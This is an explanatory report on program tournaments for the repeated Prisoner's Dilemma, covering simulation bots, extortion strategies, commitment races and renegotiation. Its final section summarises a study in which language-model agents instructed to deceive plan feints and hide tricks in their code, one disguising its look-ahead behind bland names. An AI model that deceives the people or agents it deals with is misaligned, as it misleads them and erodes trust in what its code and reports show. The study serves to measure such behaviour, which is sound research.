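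If TatForTit had cooperated throughout, it would have scored 600 points and finished in a three-way tie. By defecting early against CheeseBot, it lost two points and CheeseBot lost seven. CheeseBot's author had expected CheeseBot to predict the round-98 defection and defect in round 97. It didn't, and neither its author nor the organiser could fully explain why.

In four of the five two-way ties, FarseerBot and TatForTit both reached the second stage and eliminated each other. FarseerBot defected first in their match and won 104 to 99, but each could have scored 300 if both had cooperated throughout. In the fifth tie, FarseerBot defected against TwoFacedTit in round 43. Both then defected for the rest of the match, and FarseerBot missed the final three.

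Simulation may not have earned the leading bots many points. SimHatingTitForTat, which didn't simulate, had the second-highest average score in the first stage, behind only CheeseBot. DavidMonRoBot played tit-for-tat against most of the field, and its author thought that plain tit-for-tat would have done about as well. But small differences in score decided who advanced, and simulation could produce them. DavidMonRoBot detected that SimHatingTitForTat wasn't simulating, cooperated with it for 99 rounds and defected in the last, scoring 302 points to its opponent's 297.

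### A last-round defection discovered in round 1

Because of the same habit, DavidMonRoBot lost about 200 points against SimpleTFTseerBot, which defected if either player had defected before. Otherwise, SimpleTFTseerBot cooperated in round 100. In earlier rounds, it simulated the opponent's move in round 100, assuming both sides would cooperate until then, and copied that move.

SimpleTFTseerBot used simulation in the first 99 rounds but not in the last. DavidMonRoBot's test would therefore classify it in round 100 as a bot that didn't simulate, and DavidMonRoBot would defect because doing so seemed to carry no penalty. SimpleTFTseerBot's simulation predicted this in round 1, so it defected. DavidMonRoBot defected in response, and each bot finished with roughly 100 points instead of 300.

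DavidMonRoBot's author considered defecting in the last round against every opponent, but decided against it because other bots could easily predict the move. Defecting in the last round gains two points against tit-for-tat, but it can lose 200 points against a bot that looks ahead from round 1.

### Waiting until round 98

After the tournament, a competitor described a simpler bot that punishes planned defections but waits much longer to do so. In outline:

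```
def lookahead_bot(opponent, history):
    if anyone_defected(history):
        return D
    if len(history) == 97:                     # choosing round 98
        after_98 = history + [(C, C)]
        after_99 = after_98 + [(C, C)]
        if run(opponent, after_98) != C:       # opponent's round 99
            return D
        if run(opponent, after_99) != C:       # opponent's round 100
            return D
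    return C
```

The first rule is grim trigger, except that the bot also keeps defecting after a defection of its own. The second applies only in round 98, when the bot checks whether the opponent would defect in round 99 or 100 if both kept cooperating. If so, the bot defects immediately. It also defects immediately if a simulation runs out of time.

The bot starts its check in round 98 because ordinary punishment is too weak after that. A player facing grim trigger who cooperates until round n and defects from then on gets 3(n − 1) points before the first defection, 5 for it, and 1 for each of the 100 − n rounds left, for a total of 102 + 2n.

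| First planned defection | Points against grim trigger | Points against the look-ahead bot |
|---|---|---|
| Round 97 | 296 | 296 |
| Round 98 | 298 | 298 |
| Round 99 | 300 | At most 294 |
| Round 100 | 302 | At most 294 |
| Never | 300 | 300 |

Grim trigger's punishment makes a first defection in round 98 or earlier unprofitable. A first defection in round 99 earns as much as cooperating, and one in round 100 earns two points more. The look-ahead bot prevents the player from exploiting it in either round by defecting in the last three. It cooperates for the first 97 rounds, which gives the player 291 points. The player then gets three more points by defecting in all three remaining rounds, or two by cooperating in round 98 and then defecting.

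Defecting at random doesn't help either. If a program cooperates for 99 rounds and then defects with probability p, the bot's simulation shows a defection with probability p, and the program ends with 293 points. If the simulation shows cooperation, the program averages 300 + 2p. Its overall average is 300 − 5p − 2p², which is below 300 for every p above zero.

An opponent that can't distinguish simulated rounds from real ones therefore can't get more than 300 points against this bot. Two copies of the bot get 300 each, so they are in equilibrium. Both cooperate through the last round, even though the match has a known length.

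Checking only in round 99 would deter a defection in round 100, but a player could still defect in round 99 and score the same 300 points as by cooperating throughout. Only a player who wanted to finish ahead of the opponent would have a reason to do this, because it wins by 300 to 295. TatForTit beat DavidMonRoBot this way.

The bot has to be committed to its punishment, as in the other program equilibria. Against a program that plays tit-for-tat for 99 rounds and then defects, the bot defects from round 98 and gets 298 points, although it would get 300 by waiting until round 99.

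SimpleTFTseerBot's much harsher punishment also deters planned defections, but it loses many points when the opponent plans one anyway. The look-ahead bot and such an opponent still cooperate for 97 rounds. The look-ahead bot's main weakness is against programs that always cooperate, where it scores 300 points when it could score 500. The competitor hadn't entered such a simple bot, partly because of these programs and partly because the tournament didn't reward points alone.

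### Why two copies halt

Two programs that simulate each other's current move can loop forever. The look-ahead bot avoids this by simulating only later rounds. When two copies play each other, copy A runs copy B twice in round 98, once on a history that ends with round 98 and once on a history that ends with round 99. B is then choosing its move for round 99 or round 100, and its code runs no simulations in those rounds. It finds no defection in the history and returns C. B does the same with A, so each copy runs two short simulations in the whole match.

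Different look-ahead bots can also cooperate with each other. When the look-ahead bot simulates SimpleTFTseerBot's move in round 99, SimpleTFTseerBot simulates the look-ahead bot's move in round 100. The look-ahead bot cooperates there without simulating anything, and SimpleTFTseerBot copies that move. Both get 300 points, though they share no code. Each simulation in the chain covers a later round than the last, so the chain must stop by round 100.

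A chain of simulations that is certain to end can still take too long. If, in every round, two bots each simulated the next round for both of their own possible moves, the number of simulations could double with each remaining round. Starting from round 1, it could reach 2⁹⁹, far too many to run in five seconds.

With only one round, the entrants in 2013 needed another way to stop the chain of simulations. One participant proposed giving each bot a rank. A bot of rank 0 always cooperates, and a bot of any higher rank copies what its opponent does against a bot one rank lower. When two of these bots play each other, their simulations soon reach rank 0, so both cooperate. An opponent can exploit a bot of rank 10 by cooperating with rank 9 and defecting against rank 10. It has to guess the rank exactly, so the participant suggested choosing the rank at random.

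Another participant pointed out that PrudentBot would defect against every rank above 0. It defects against rank 0 because rank 0 always cooperates. Rank 1 copies that defection, so PrudentBot defects against rank 1 too, and the same happens at each higher rank. A ranked bot tests its opponent against a slightly different program, which the opponent may have good reason to treat differently. The look-ahead bot instead tests how the opponent will play against the look-ahead bot itself later in the same match.

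### Elimination and the value of harming a rival

A bot advanced by scoring more than its rivals, so lowering a rival's score could help as much as raising its own. CheeseBot had the highest average score in the first stage by a clear margin, and its author noted that it would have won outright if points had decided the tournament. Under the elimination rules, it shared first place and was eliminated before the end in 32 runs. The first-stage average is a better guide than the number of wins to which bot earns the most against these opponents.

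DefectBot's author, whose bot never survived the first stage, had suggested the elimination format, arguing that a bot can do well in a single stage by exploiting weak programs, but in nature and in markets weak competitors disappear and successful strategies have to manage without them. In trial runs with example bots, the organiser found that elimination usually ended in a tie among bots that cooperated if their opponents did. The many ties in the real tournament were therefore partly due to the format and partly to the bots' skill.

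### Time limits and a small field

A bot's move could depend on how fast the computer was running. TwoFacedTit contained no randomness, but in one run, unlike in other runs, it defected against FarseerBot in round 50. Both bots then defected for the rest of the match. The most likely cause is a simulation that took slightly too long, but nobody confirmed this.

Nested time limits caused another problem before the deadline. A participant had written TrollBot as a test case. It simulated its opponent for up to 10 milliseconds and did the opposite of what it saw, yet it outscored most of the example bots. One of those bots ran its own simulation inside TrollBot's, also with a 10-millisecond limit. When the outer limit expired, the code for the inner limit intercepted the signal and responded as if the inner limit had expired. The outer simulation then carried on and returned a C, as if it had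 finished in time, so TrollBot defected. TrollBot won all 100 rounds against that bot, by 500 points to 0. The participant who found the fault proposed a repair, but warned that some results would still depend on which of two processes finished first.

The 1,000 runs give little evidence of how the bots would do against other opponents. They repeated matches among the same eleven programs, most of which contained no randomness, so they mainly measured the effects of timing and of AnderBot's and Pip's erratic play. Two of the eleven had the same author, who sent FarseerBot to replace SimpleTFTseerBot, but the organiser entered both. Several entrants had expected to face simple bots such as "always cooperate", but there were none, so code for exploiting weak opponents was of little use. If many had been entered, CheeseBot would probably have gained more from its second rule, and the look-ahead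 bot would have fallen behind.

### Mutual defection as another equilibrium

Simulation made a cooperative equilibrium possible, but two programs that always defect are still best replies to each other. The same is true in a whole tournament of such programs. If ten entrants submit DefectBot and one submits tit-for-tat, each DefectBot scores 1,004 points in the first stage and tit-for-tat scores 990.

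FarseerBot's author suggested making every bot also play a match against itself. Tit-for-tat would then gain 300 points and each DefectBot only 100, so tit-for-tat would lead by 1,290 to 1,104. The organiser had included these matches in the first draft of the rules, but removed them after DefectBot's author objected that they favoured cooperation and that the game would no longer be a Prisoner's Dilemma.

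Another participant argued that the game wasn't a Prisoner's Dilemma even without them. If everyone submits the same deterministic program, everyone ties for first place whether the programs cooperate or defect, so mutual cooperation is no better than mutual defection for an entrant who cares only about winning.

The participant also objected to the tournament being announced as a "program equilibrium" contest, since programs like CliqueBot can't work without the opponent's text. The organiser agreed the name was misleading. The look-ahead bot is an equilibrium of a game in which programs can run each other, a narrower kind of access than in Tennenholtz's theory.

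FarseerBot's author thought that this restriction might make it easier for designers to coordinate, because they would only have to write bots that cooperate when defection would bring punishment, rather than all choose the same version of CliqueBot. Another competitor replied that simulation also allows unequal equilibria, and described two bots, ExtortionBot and WeakBot, that are best replies to each other even though one gets 400 points and the other 100.

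## Programs that demand more than an equal share

ExtortionBot defects for the first 80 rounds. If its opponent cooperated in all of them, it then cooperates for the last 20. Otherwise it defects to the end. WeakBot first simulates its opponent to find out whether cooperating for 80 rounds would get it 20 rounds of cooperation in return. If so, WeakBot cooperates for the first 80 rounds and defects in the last 20. If not, it defects throughout.

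| Rounds | ExtortionBot | WeakBot | ExtortionBot's points | WeakBot's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–80 | D | C | 400 | 0 |
| 81–100 | C | D | 0 | 100 |
| Total | | | 400 | 100 |

Neither designer can gain by switching to another program. Against ExtortionBot, a player who cooperates for 80 rounds scores nothing in those rounds and at most 20 × 5 = 100 points afterwards. A player who defects earlier faces a defection in every round and also scores at most 100. Against WeakBot, a program that passes the test scores at most 80 × 5 = 400 points, and one that fails scores at most 100. To score more than 400, a program would have to cooperate in the simulation and defect in the last 20 rounds of the match, which it can't do if it can't tell the simulation from the match.

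But WeakBot gains nothing by giving in, since "always defect" also gets 100 points against ExtortionBot. A designer who expects the opponent to read the code and choose the best reply should offer slightly more. Suppose a program defects for 67 rounds and then, if the opponent cooperated throughout, plays grim trigger for the other 33. The opponent's best reply is to cooperate for 99 rounds and defect in the last, which earns 32 × 3 + 5 = 101 points. The program gets 67 × 5 + 32 × 3 = 431, compared with 300 for the look-ahead bot against its own best reply. Both players also score more than in the original pair, because a round of mutual cooperation produces six points in total, one more than a round of exploitation.

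Demanding more than an equal share loses points if opponents don't adapt. ExtortionBot gets only 104 points against the look-ahead bot, which defects in every round after the first. In a population of look-ahead bots and WeakBots, ExtortionBot does better than the look-ahead bot only if WeakBots make up more than about 39% of it.

### Extortion based on the last round

ExtortionBot needs a record of 80 rounds, but Press and Dyson (2012) showed in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* that a program can extort its opponent by looking only at the previous round. Their *extortion strategies* keep the program's surplus at a fixed multiple of the opponent's, where a player's surplus is its average score above the 1 point for mutual defection.

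A strategy of this kind consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each outcome of the previous round. The table shows Press and Dyson's example with a factor of 3. Each outcome lists the program's own move first. The third column gives the difference between the new probability of cooperating and the program's previous move, counting C as 1 and D as 0.

| Previous round | Chance of C | Change from the last move | Program's surplus minus 3 × opponent's |
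|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 11/13 | −4/26 | 2 − 6 = −4 |
| CD | 1/2 | −13/26 | −1 − 12 = −13 |
| DC | 7/26 | +7/26 | 4 + 3 = 7 |
| DD | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column is always 26 times the third. Press and Dyson derived the result from the determinant of a matrix, but Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012), in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, give a simpler proof:

1. Add up the average changes in the third column over a whole match. All the intermediate rounds cancel, which leaves the program's chance of cooperating after the last round minus its chance in round 1. This is between −1 and 1.
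2. The last column therefore adds up to between −26 and 26 points on average, however long the match is.
3. Divided by the number of rounds, this total approaches zero. In the long run, the program's surplus is three times the opponent's.

The proof holds however the opponent chooses its moves, so the opponent can't change the ratio by having a longer memory or a copy of the program's code. Over 100 rounds, the average departure from the ratio is at most 0.26 points a round.

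The opponent still controls the size of both surpluses. If it always cooperates, the program ends up cooperating in 7/11 of the rounds. The opponent then averages 3 × 7/11 ≈ 1.91 points and the program averages 3 × 7/11 + 5 × 4/11 ≈ 3.73. If the opponent always defects, both end up with 1. An opponent that cares only about its own long-run score should therefore cooperate in every round, although in a match of known length it would defect in the last round.

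The designer can choose other factors:

| Factor | Program's score | Fully cooperative opponent's score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 3.73 | 1.91 |
| 5 | 3.94 | 1.59 |
| 10 | 4.13 | 1.31 |
| No limit | Approaches 4.33 | Approaches 1 |

Tit-for-tat is one of the strategies with a factor of 1. As the factor rises, the opponent has less reason to cooperate. Press and Dyson also tested a factor of 5 against a simulated player that made small changes to its strategy whenever the changes raised its score. The player ended up cooperating fully in all ten runs they show, but they didn't prove that this always happens.

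### Refusing to be extorted

If two programs both use a factor of 3, each one's surplus must be three times the other's. Both surpluses must then be zero, so each program averages 1 point per round. With the probabilities above, both programs defect forever after the first round of mutual defection.

Press and Dyson compare extortion with the *ultimatum game*, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. If the extortioner will never change its strategy, the opponent only loses points by refusing. But if a designer commits to refusing, and can show this before the other side chooses a program, the other side does better with a fair program, which earns it 3 points a round, than with extortion, which earns it 1.

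The refusal can be partial. Under a factor of 3, an extortioner who averages 3 points leaves the opponent with 1.67. If the opponent cooperates just enough to keep the extortioner slightly below 3, extortion already scores less than fairness. The opponent then loses about 0.24 points a round compared with giving in, whereas refusing completely loses 0.91. Complete refusal is worthwhile if it has more than a 45% chance of making the other side switch to a fair program. For partial refusal, the chance only has to be above about 18%. *Outlearning extortioners* calls strategies that hold out against extortion "unbending" and argues that they can foster fairness.

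Players can also use the mathematics of extortion to protect an equal split. Some of Press and Dyson's strategies fix the opponent's score instead of the ratio. For example, a program that cooperates with probabilities 1, 1/2, 3/4 and 1/2 after CC, CD, DC and DD gives its opponent a long-run average of 3 points whatever the opponent does. In the online discussion *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent"* (2012), Press proposes a treaty in which each player sets the other's score to 3. Under the treaty, a player whose score falls may lower the other's by the same amount for the same length of time. Cheating can't raise the cheater's score, because only the other player controls it.

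### The race to commit first

If one designer publishes an extortion program first, the other's best reply is to cooperate fully. If the other designer first publishes a program that refuses extortion, the best reply is a fair program. If both commit without seeing the other's choice, an extortion program may be paired with one that refuses extortion, and both sides then get about 1 point a round.

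Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, describes this danger for agents that choose entirely by the expected consequences of their actions. Such agents give in to an opponent who has already committed, because they don't care whether their current options result from a threat. Each agent therefore wants to commit as early as possible, perhaps before it has thought about what the other will do. Two hasty commitments can be incompatible and lead to an outcome that both agents wanted to avoid.

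An agent that simulates its opponent and discovers a demand may find it best to accept, so it might prefer not to simulate it, as in the number game described earlier. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* originally argued that a superintelligent AI could resist the pressure to accept by not simulating the other side until it had made its own commitment. In April 2025, the author reported a possibly fatal flaw and narrowed the claim to say that the method might still keep a small conflict between two commitments from turning into a disaster.

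Another proposal is a mandatory delay before commitments become binding. When the delay ends, each side confirms or withdraws its commitment, and can make that choice depend on what the others have decided. This could start a new race over the final decisions, which the rules would also have to address.

A designer could also reward an opponent whose code visibly does its part in a plan that is good for both. The opponent's designer would then have a reason to write such code and make it easy to read. But working out the plan requires thinking about the opponent before committing, which agents racing to commit first may be afraid to do. The approach is more likely to work if each side starts out confident enough that the other will cooperate.

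### Renegotiating after a clash

Other researchers accept that programs may make incompatible demands and try to limit the damage. A *Pareto improvement* makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022) consider players who send representatives to play for them, and look for new instructions that guarantee every player at least as much as the original instructions would have, without anyone having to estimate how the representatives will play.

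In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025) apply this idea to programs that can read each other's code. The programs can renegotiate if their original demands would lead to an outcome that is worse than necessary for both players. Under conditions on the players' beliefs that DiGiovanni et al. call mild, each player prefers a program that can renegotiate. Under similar conditions, each player is willing to move at least to the point where they get the lowest payoff they could get in any *efficient* outcome, meaning one where neither player can do better without the other doing worse.

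Suppose two designers both demand a factor of 3, and the only efficient agreements they will consider range from 3.73 points for the first and 1.91 for the second to the reverse. Without renegotiation, their incompatible demands leave each with 1 point. With renegotiation, both programs can cooperate in 5/11 of the rounds and defect in the rest, which gives each 1.91. Accepting this outcome doesn't reward a player for making a tougher demand, because the player gets no more than the worst of those agreements would give them.

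Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton explain in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* that renegotiation helps only if both players use it and are sufficiently transparent to each other. They don't have to agree on a particular improvement in advance. A player who expected opponents to treat renegotiating programs more harshly would have a reason not to use one.

The guarantee also depends on which agreements are possible. In the full repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, one efficient outcome is for one player to always cooperate while the other always defects. The cooperator gets 0, so the guaranteed minimum is lower than the 1 point from mutual defection and gives neither player useful protection. DiGiovanni and colleagues proved that renegotiation can't guarantee more than their bound, so players need another way to choose between an equal split and an unequal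 one.

### Extortion in evolving populations

An extortioner never does worse than its opponent in the long run, but extortion may still not spread, because a successful strategy gains more copies, and copies of an extortion strategy do badly against each other.

*Generous strategies* reverse the demand by taking the larger share of any loss, measured as how far each player's score falls below the 3 points for mutual cooperation. One such strategy, whose loss is three times its opponent's, cooperates with probabilities 1, 2/11, 1 and 4/11 after CC, CD, DC and DD. It gets 3 points against a program that always cooperates, but only 0.69 against one that always defects, which gets 2.23.

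The two linear relations are enough to work out the long-run scores when these strategies meet. Each cell shows the average score of the strategy on the left:

| | Against extortion | Against tit-for-tat | Against generous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion, factor 3 | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Generous, factor 3 | 1.5 | 3 | 3 |

When an extortioner meets a generous player, the extortioner gets 2.5 points and the generous player gets 1.5. Two extortioners get only 1 point each, and two generous players get 3 each. In a large population, a lone generous player therefore scores more than the extortioners around it, and a lone extortioner scores less than the generous players around it. Extortion can still do well in a tiny population. If one extortioner joins two generous players, it averages 2.5 points and they average 2.25, because half of each generous player's matches are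 against the extortioner. If it joins four generous players, they average more than it does.

Hilbe and colleagues simulated populations in which players copied more successful strategies and occasionally tried new ones. With their settings, extortion lasted only in populations of up to about ten players. In larger populations, it could help cooperation get started. Extortioners do as well as unconditional defectors when the two meet, so they can replace the defectors by chance. Win-stay, lose-switch can then replace the extortioners. Tit-for-tat can help cooperation start in the same way. These simulations used payoffs other than 5, 3, 1 and 0, but Hilbe and colleagues report that Christoph Adami and Arend Hintze also found that extortion doesn't last in large populations with those payoffs.

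The result changes when the two players come from separate populations, so that extortioners don't play each other. Hilbe and colleagues simulated 80 host organisms, each with 25 symbionts. When both species evolved at the same speed, both ended up defecting. When the symbionts evolved 500 times faster, the hosts came to use extortion and took more than 90% of the surplus. The slower species gained because it kept its strategy long enough for the other to adapt to it, much like a designer who can't revise a program.

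Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, simulated 1,000 populations of 100 players that started with extortion strategies. When players could use only strategies that enforce a linear relation between the two players' scores, the populations moved towards generosity. When players could use any strategy based on the previous round, populations spent over 100 times longer near the most stable generous strategies than expected by chance.

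These stable strategies can't be too generous. In a population of 100, the opponent must lose at least 51% as much as the generous player. The factor-3 generous strategy above is too forgiving, because its opponent loses only a third as much. Tit-for-tat, which makes both players lose equally, isn't among the stable strategies either.

Generous strategies also recover better than tit-for-tat when a player defects by accident. Two copies of the factor-3 generous strategy return to mutual cooperation after 5.5 rounds on average, whereas two copies of tit-for-tat alternate defections.

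### Extortion against people

*Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014) reports a test of extortion on 60 biology students. Each student played 60 rounds against one of four programs, two extortionate and two generous, without knowing the match length or that the opponent was a program. The payoffs were 50, 30, 10 and 0 euro cents, ten times those used here.

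The extortionate programs beat the students they played, but earned less than the generous programs. In this report's units, the two extortionate programs averaged 1.92 and 2.08 points a round, and the two generous ones 2.35 and 2.37. Students cooperated in 34.2% of rounds against extortion and 67.7% against generosity. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing extortion never cooperated, compared with one in 30 of those facing generosity.

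Refusing to cooperate reduced the extortion program's earnings more than the student's. When a student cooperated 10% less often with the stronger extortion program, the program lost 2.9 cents a round and the student lost 1.1 cents. Over half the participants said afterwards that a concern for equality had influenced them. The students may also have had too little time to learn that cooperating would earn them more, although the generous programs were just as complicated and offered similar rewards for cooperating.

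In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016) separated these explanations by varying the match length and what people knew about their opponent. They assigned 256 students to eight groups of 32. Each group played about 60 or 500 rounds against an extortionate or generous program, and the researchers told half the groups that the opponent was a fixed computer program.

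| Rounds | Told about the program? | Which program earned more |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | No | Generous |
| 500 | No | Generous |
| 60 | Yes | No significant difference |
| 500 | Yes | Extortionate, 2.943 to 2.263 |

Extortion did better only when people knew about the program and had a long match in which to learn. In those matches, they cooperated at similar rates with the extortion program (68.4%) and the generous one (64.5%). The extortion program averaged 3.127 points per round over the last 60 rounds, slightly more than the 3 points it would have earned from steady mutual cooperation, but its average over the whole match was below 3. Neither experiment included tit-for-tat, so the results don't show whether extortion would have earned more than an ordinary reciprocal strategy.

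People also try extortion. *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* (D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo, 2021) found that extortion succeeded only in games where it was part of a Nash equilibrium. In other games, attempts at extortion made cooperation break down. In the 2019 experiment *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, extortionate players earned less than generous ones unless the researchers added a €10 bonus. They didn't become more generous when their partners punished them.

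Unequal power can make extortion profitable without a bonus. *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* (2016) reports a treatment in which some players could replace their partners. Of the 29 players with this power, 13 became extortioners. They earned 27.1 cents on average, compared with 22.1 for the other 16. The extortioners' partners earned 16.1 cents, while the partners of the other 16 earned 22.1.

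## Language models that write programs for the repeated game

People wrote nearly all the programs in the earlier sections, and none of the programs changed during play. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Swadesh Sistla and Max Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) reports an experiment in which language models wrote the programs and could rewrite them after every match. When programs can be rewritten between matches, an author has to consider both what the opponent's current program will do and what the opponent will write next.

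### Ten matches with a rewrite before each

Two agents, both running the language model Kimi K2, play ten matches of ten rounds each, with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Before each match, each agent reads the opponent's program from the previous match and the record of all earlier matches. It then describes a strategy in plain English and turns the description into a Python function. The opponent doesn't see the description.

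During the match, each function receives both players' moves so far, its own text and the opponent's current text. An agent has access only to its opponent's previous program when it writes its own, but its program can respond to the opponent's current one. The agents are told how many rounds and matches there will be.

### How one program affects the next

Rewriting makes each program part of the evidence from which the opponent writes its next one. An agent can lose a lot by ignoring this. Suppose both agents start with tit-for-tat, their programs react only to past moves, and before each new match both submit the best reply to the other's previous program:

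| Match | Both programs defect from | Points each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Never | 30 |
| 2 | Round 10 | 28 |
| 3 | Round 9 | 26 |
| … | … | … |
| 10 | Round 2 | 12 |

Each agent ends with 210 points over the ten matches, when it could have had 300. The agents are carrying out backward induction one match at a time. Before match 2, each agent expects 32 points from defecting in round 10, but the other agent makes the same change and both get 28.

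An agent that looks ahead would also consider its losses in the next match. If it alone defects in round 10, it gains 2 points. If it then returns to tit-for-tat, but its opponent has read the old program and defects in rounds 9 and 10, it gets 25 points in that next match instead of 30. The agents write no programs after match 10, so in that match only a program that reads the opponent's current code can deter a planned last-round defection.

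### Three instructions

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner gave the agents one of three instructions:

- *Payoff maximisers* try to get the highest final score and defend it against attempts to reduce it.
- *Cooperative agents* also try to maximise their score, but as cooperatively as possible and without deceiving or harming the opponent. They may defend themselves against exploitation.
- *Deceptive agents* may mislead the opponent wherever it helps their score. They should describe any trick in the plain-English plan and keep it hidden in the code.

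Of the three instructions, only the deceptive one includes a reminder that the opponent will read the agent's code before writing later programs. If agents given this instruction behave differently, the reason could be the permission to deceive, the reminder, or both.

### Scores and tactics

In general, all three types scored best against cooperative agents. Payoff maximisers and deceptive agents exploited the cooperative ones to what the researchers call a moderate extent. Deceptive agents did not substantially outscore their opponents. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the best-scoring type varied with the pairing. The paper shows the average for each pairing only as a bar in a chart, so it is hard to say how much the cooperative agents lost.

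To classify the tactics, the researchers asked another model, GPT-4o, to compare each program with the opponent's previous one.

| Instruction | Typical tactics |
|---|---|
| Cooperative | Mostly countermeasures, with some direct imitation of the opponent; few attempts at exploitation |
| Deceptive | The most attempts at exploitation, and the only frequent use of feints |
| Payoff-maximising | A mixture of countermeasures and exploitation |

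After the first match, GPT-4o found no link to the opponent's previous program in only 9.9% of cases, so the agents adapted to what they had read. The count of feints is weaker evidence, because GPT-4o could read the plain-English plans, in which the deceptive agents were told to explain their tricks. The count therefore shows how often agents planned to mislead their opponents, but not how often opponents were misled.

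The researchers also traced whether each program used its opponent's code during the match. Programs did this most often in the first match, and the rate then fell sharply. In the first match, an agent has no earlier program to study, so its own program has to read the opponent's code during play. Later, the agents studied the code between matches, and their programs for the Prisoner's Dilemma became simpler. Many were variants of tit-for-tat that used only past moves.

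Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner describe these variants as nearly optimal and difficult to exploit. Over ten rounds, the best reply to plain tit-for-tat scores 32 points and tit-for-tat scores 27, so the possible loss is small. But because the agents no longer read code during play, they have no protection against a defection in round 10. The reported scores are averages over whole matches, so they don't show whether cooperation usually lasted to the end.

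There was also no comparison group of agents that couldn't see each other's code. Language models might write variants of tit-for-tat for this game anyway, in which case seeing the code would have made little difference. In a separate test, DeepSeek-V3 wrote programs meant to cooperate with similar code. They cooperated in 85.5% of moves, but the prompt had also suggested tit-for-tat as a fallback.

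### A program built around its opponent's last version

The only program the paper prints in full plays a second game, the *Coin Game*. Two players move around a small grid with one red coin and one blue coin. A player gets 1 point for collecting either coin, but if the coin is the opponent's colour, the opponent loses 2 points. Players therefore cooperate by collecting only coins of their own colour.

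A deceptive agent wrote the program for its ninth match against a payoff maximiser. It had noticed that the opponent's previous program followed a fixed rule for choosing which coin to chase. In outline, the new program works like this:

```
def coin_program(board):
    for move in my_possible_moves:
        reply = opponents_previous_rule(board, move)
        value[move] = my_gain(move, reply) - opponents_gain(move, reply)
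    return the move with the highest value
```

Unlike tit-for-tat, the coin program ignores past moves, so the opponent cannot earn better treatment during the match. It also ignores the opponent's current code and instead uses a copy of the rule from the opponent's eighth program. If the opponent has changed that rule, the predictions are out of date.

Unlike tit-for-tat, the program also takes the opponent's losses into account. It values the opponent's coin at 2 and its own at 1, although either would add 1 point to its score. The agent was told only to maximise its own score.

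The printed code doesn't fully carry out the plan. The plan called for a decoy function that looked like a simple rule, and for comments describing the program as a slightly improved version of that rule. The final program has neither, and hides the look-ahead only by giving its functions bland names. It also seems to swap the coins when predicting the opponent. According to the plan, the opponent usually chases its own coin, but the code predicts that it will usually chase the other one.

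### Which instruction spreads

To find out which of the three types would do best in the long run, the researchers simulated a population that began with equal numbers of each and in which types that scored above average became more common.

In the Coin Game, payoff maximisers took over whatever the starting mixture. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, populations of only cooperative agents and of only deceptive agents were both stable, so the starting mixture determined which stable outcome a population reached.

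The same thing happens with two familiar programs. In a 50-round match, the length the researchers list for this experiment, two copies of tit-for-tat get 150 points each and two copies of "always defect" get 50. Against each other, tit-for-tat gets 49 and the defector gets 54. If x is the share of tit-for-tat in the population, its average score is higher than the defector's when 150x + 49(1 − x) > 54x + 50(1 − x), which means x > 1/97. Tit-for-tat therefore spreads if it starts above about 1% of the population and dies out if it starts below that.

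Deceptive agents in a stable population don't necessarily all defect. "Deceptive" describes the instruction they were given, and they could still write programs that mostly cooperate with each other.

The researchers call the stable outcomes approximate program equilibria, but the simulation tests only switches to the other two instructions, not to every possible program.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that cooperation did better in the Prisoner's Dilemma because tit-for-tat is easy to program, while the Coin Game requires reasoning about space and time. Training data could also explain the difference. Kimi K2's training data probably includes many descriptions of tit-for-tat, but the Coin Game has no equally famous solution. They acknowledge that existing writing about classical strategies may have influenced the programs. Their experiment can't separate this influence from the effect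 of simplicity, because tit-for-tat is both the best-known strategy and one of the simplest.

### Can language models read a strategy?

An agent can adapt to its opponent's code only if it understands the code. The researchers tested this understanding with 239 programs from the Axelrod library, a public collection of strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The programs average 76 lines, and 85 of them use random numbers. A model had to say whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The researchers ran the programs to get the correct answers.

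The models saw three versions of each program:

1. The original code.
2. A *masked* version without comments, in which a neutral label replaced the name of the strategy.
3. An *obfuscated* version, in which random strings replaced the names of the functions and variables as well.

These are some of the scores from 2025:

| Model | Original | Masked | Obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
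| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6% | 84.2% | 83.4% |
| Kimi K2 | 86.7% | 85.9% | 83.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 86.3% | 87.6% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| Mistral Small | 79.7% | 80.1% | 73.9% |

The last four models reasoned step by step before answering, as prompted. This made a large difference for some models. Without it, Mistral Small scored 40.2% on the original code, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

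The small drop from the original to the obfuscated code suggests that the models were not just recognising names. They could still have recognised a well-known strategy such as tit-for-tat from its structure, which renaming variables does not change.

The question also leaves out most of what a player needs to know. Tit-for-tat, grim trigger and "always cooperate" all cooperate for ten rounds with a constant cooperator, so the right answer is "yes" for all three. But a player does best against "always cooperate" by defecting in every round, which earns 50 points, and best against the other two by defecting only in round 10, which earns 32. A model would have to predict what each program does after a defection to tell them apart. A program that waits until round 11 to defect also counts as cooperative.

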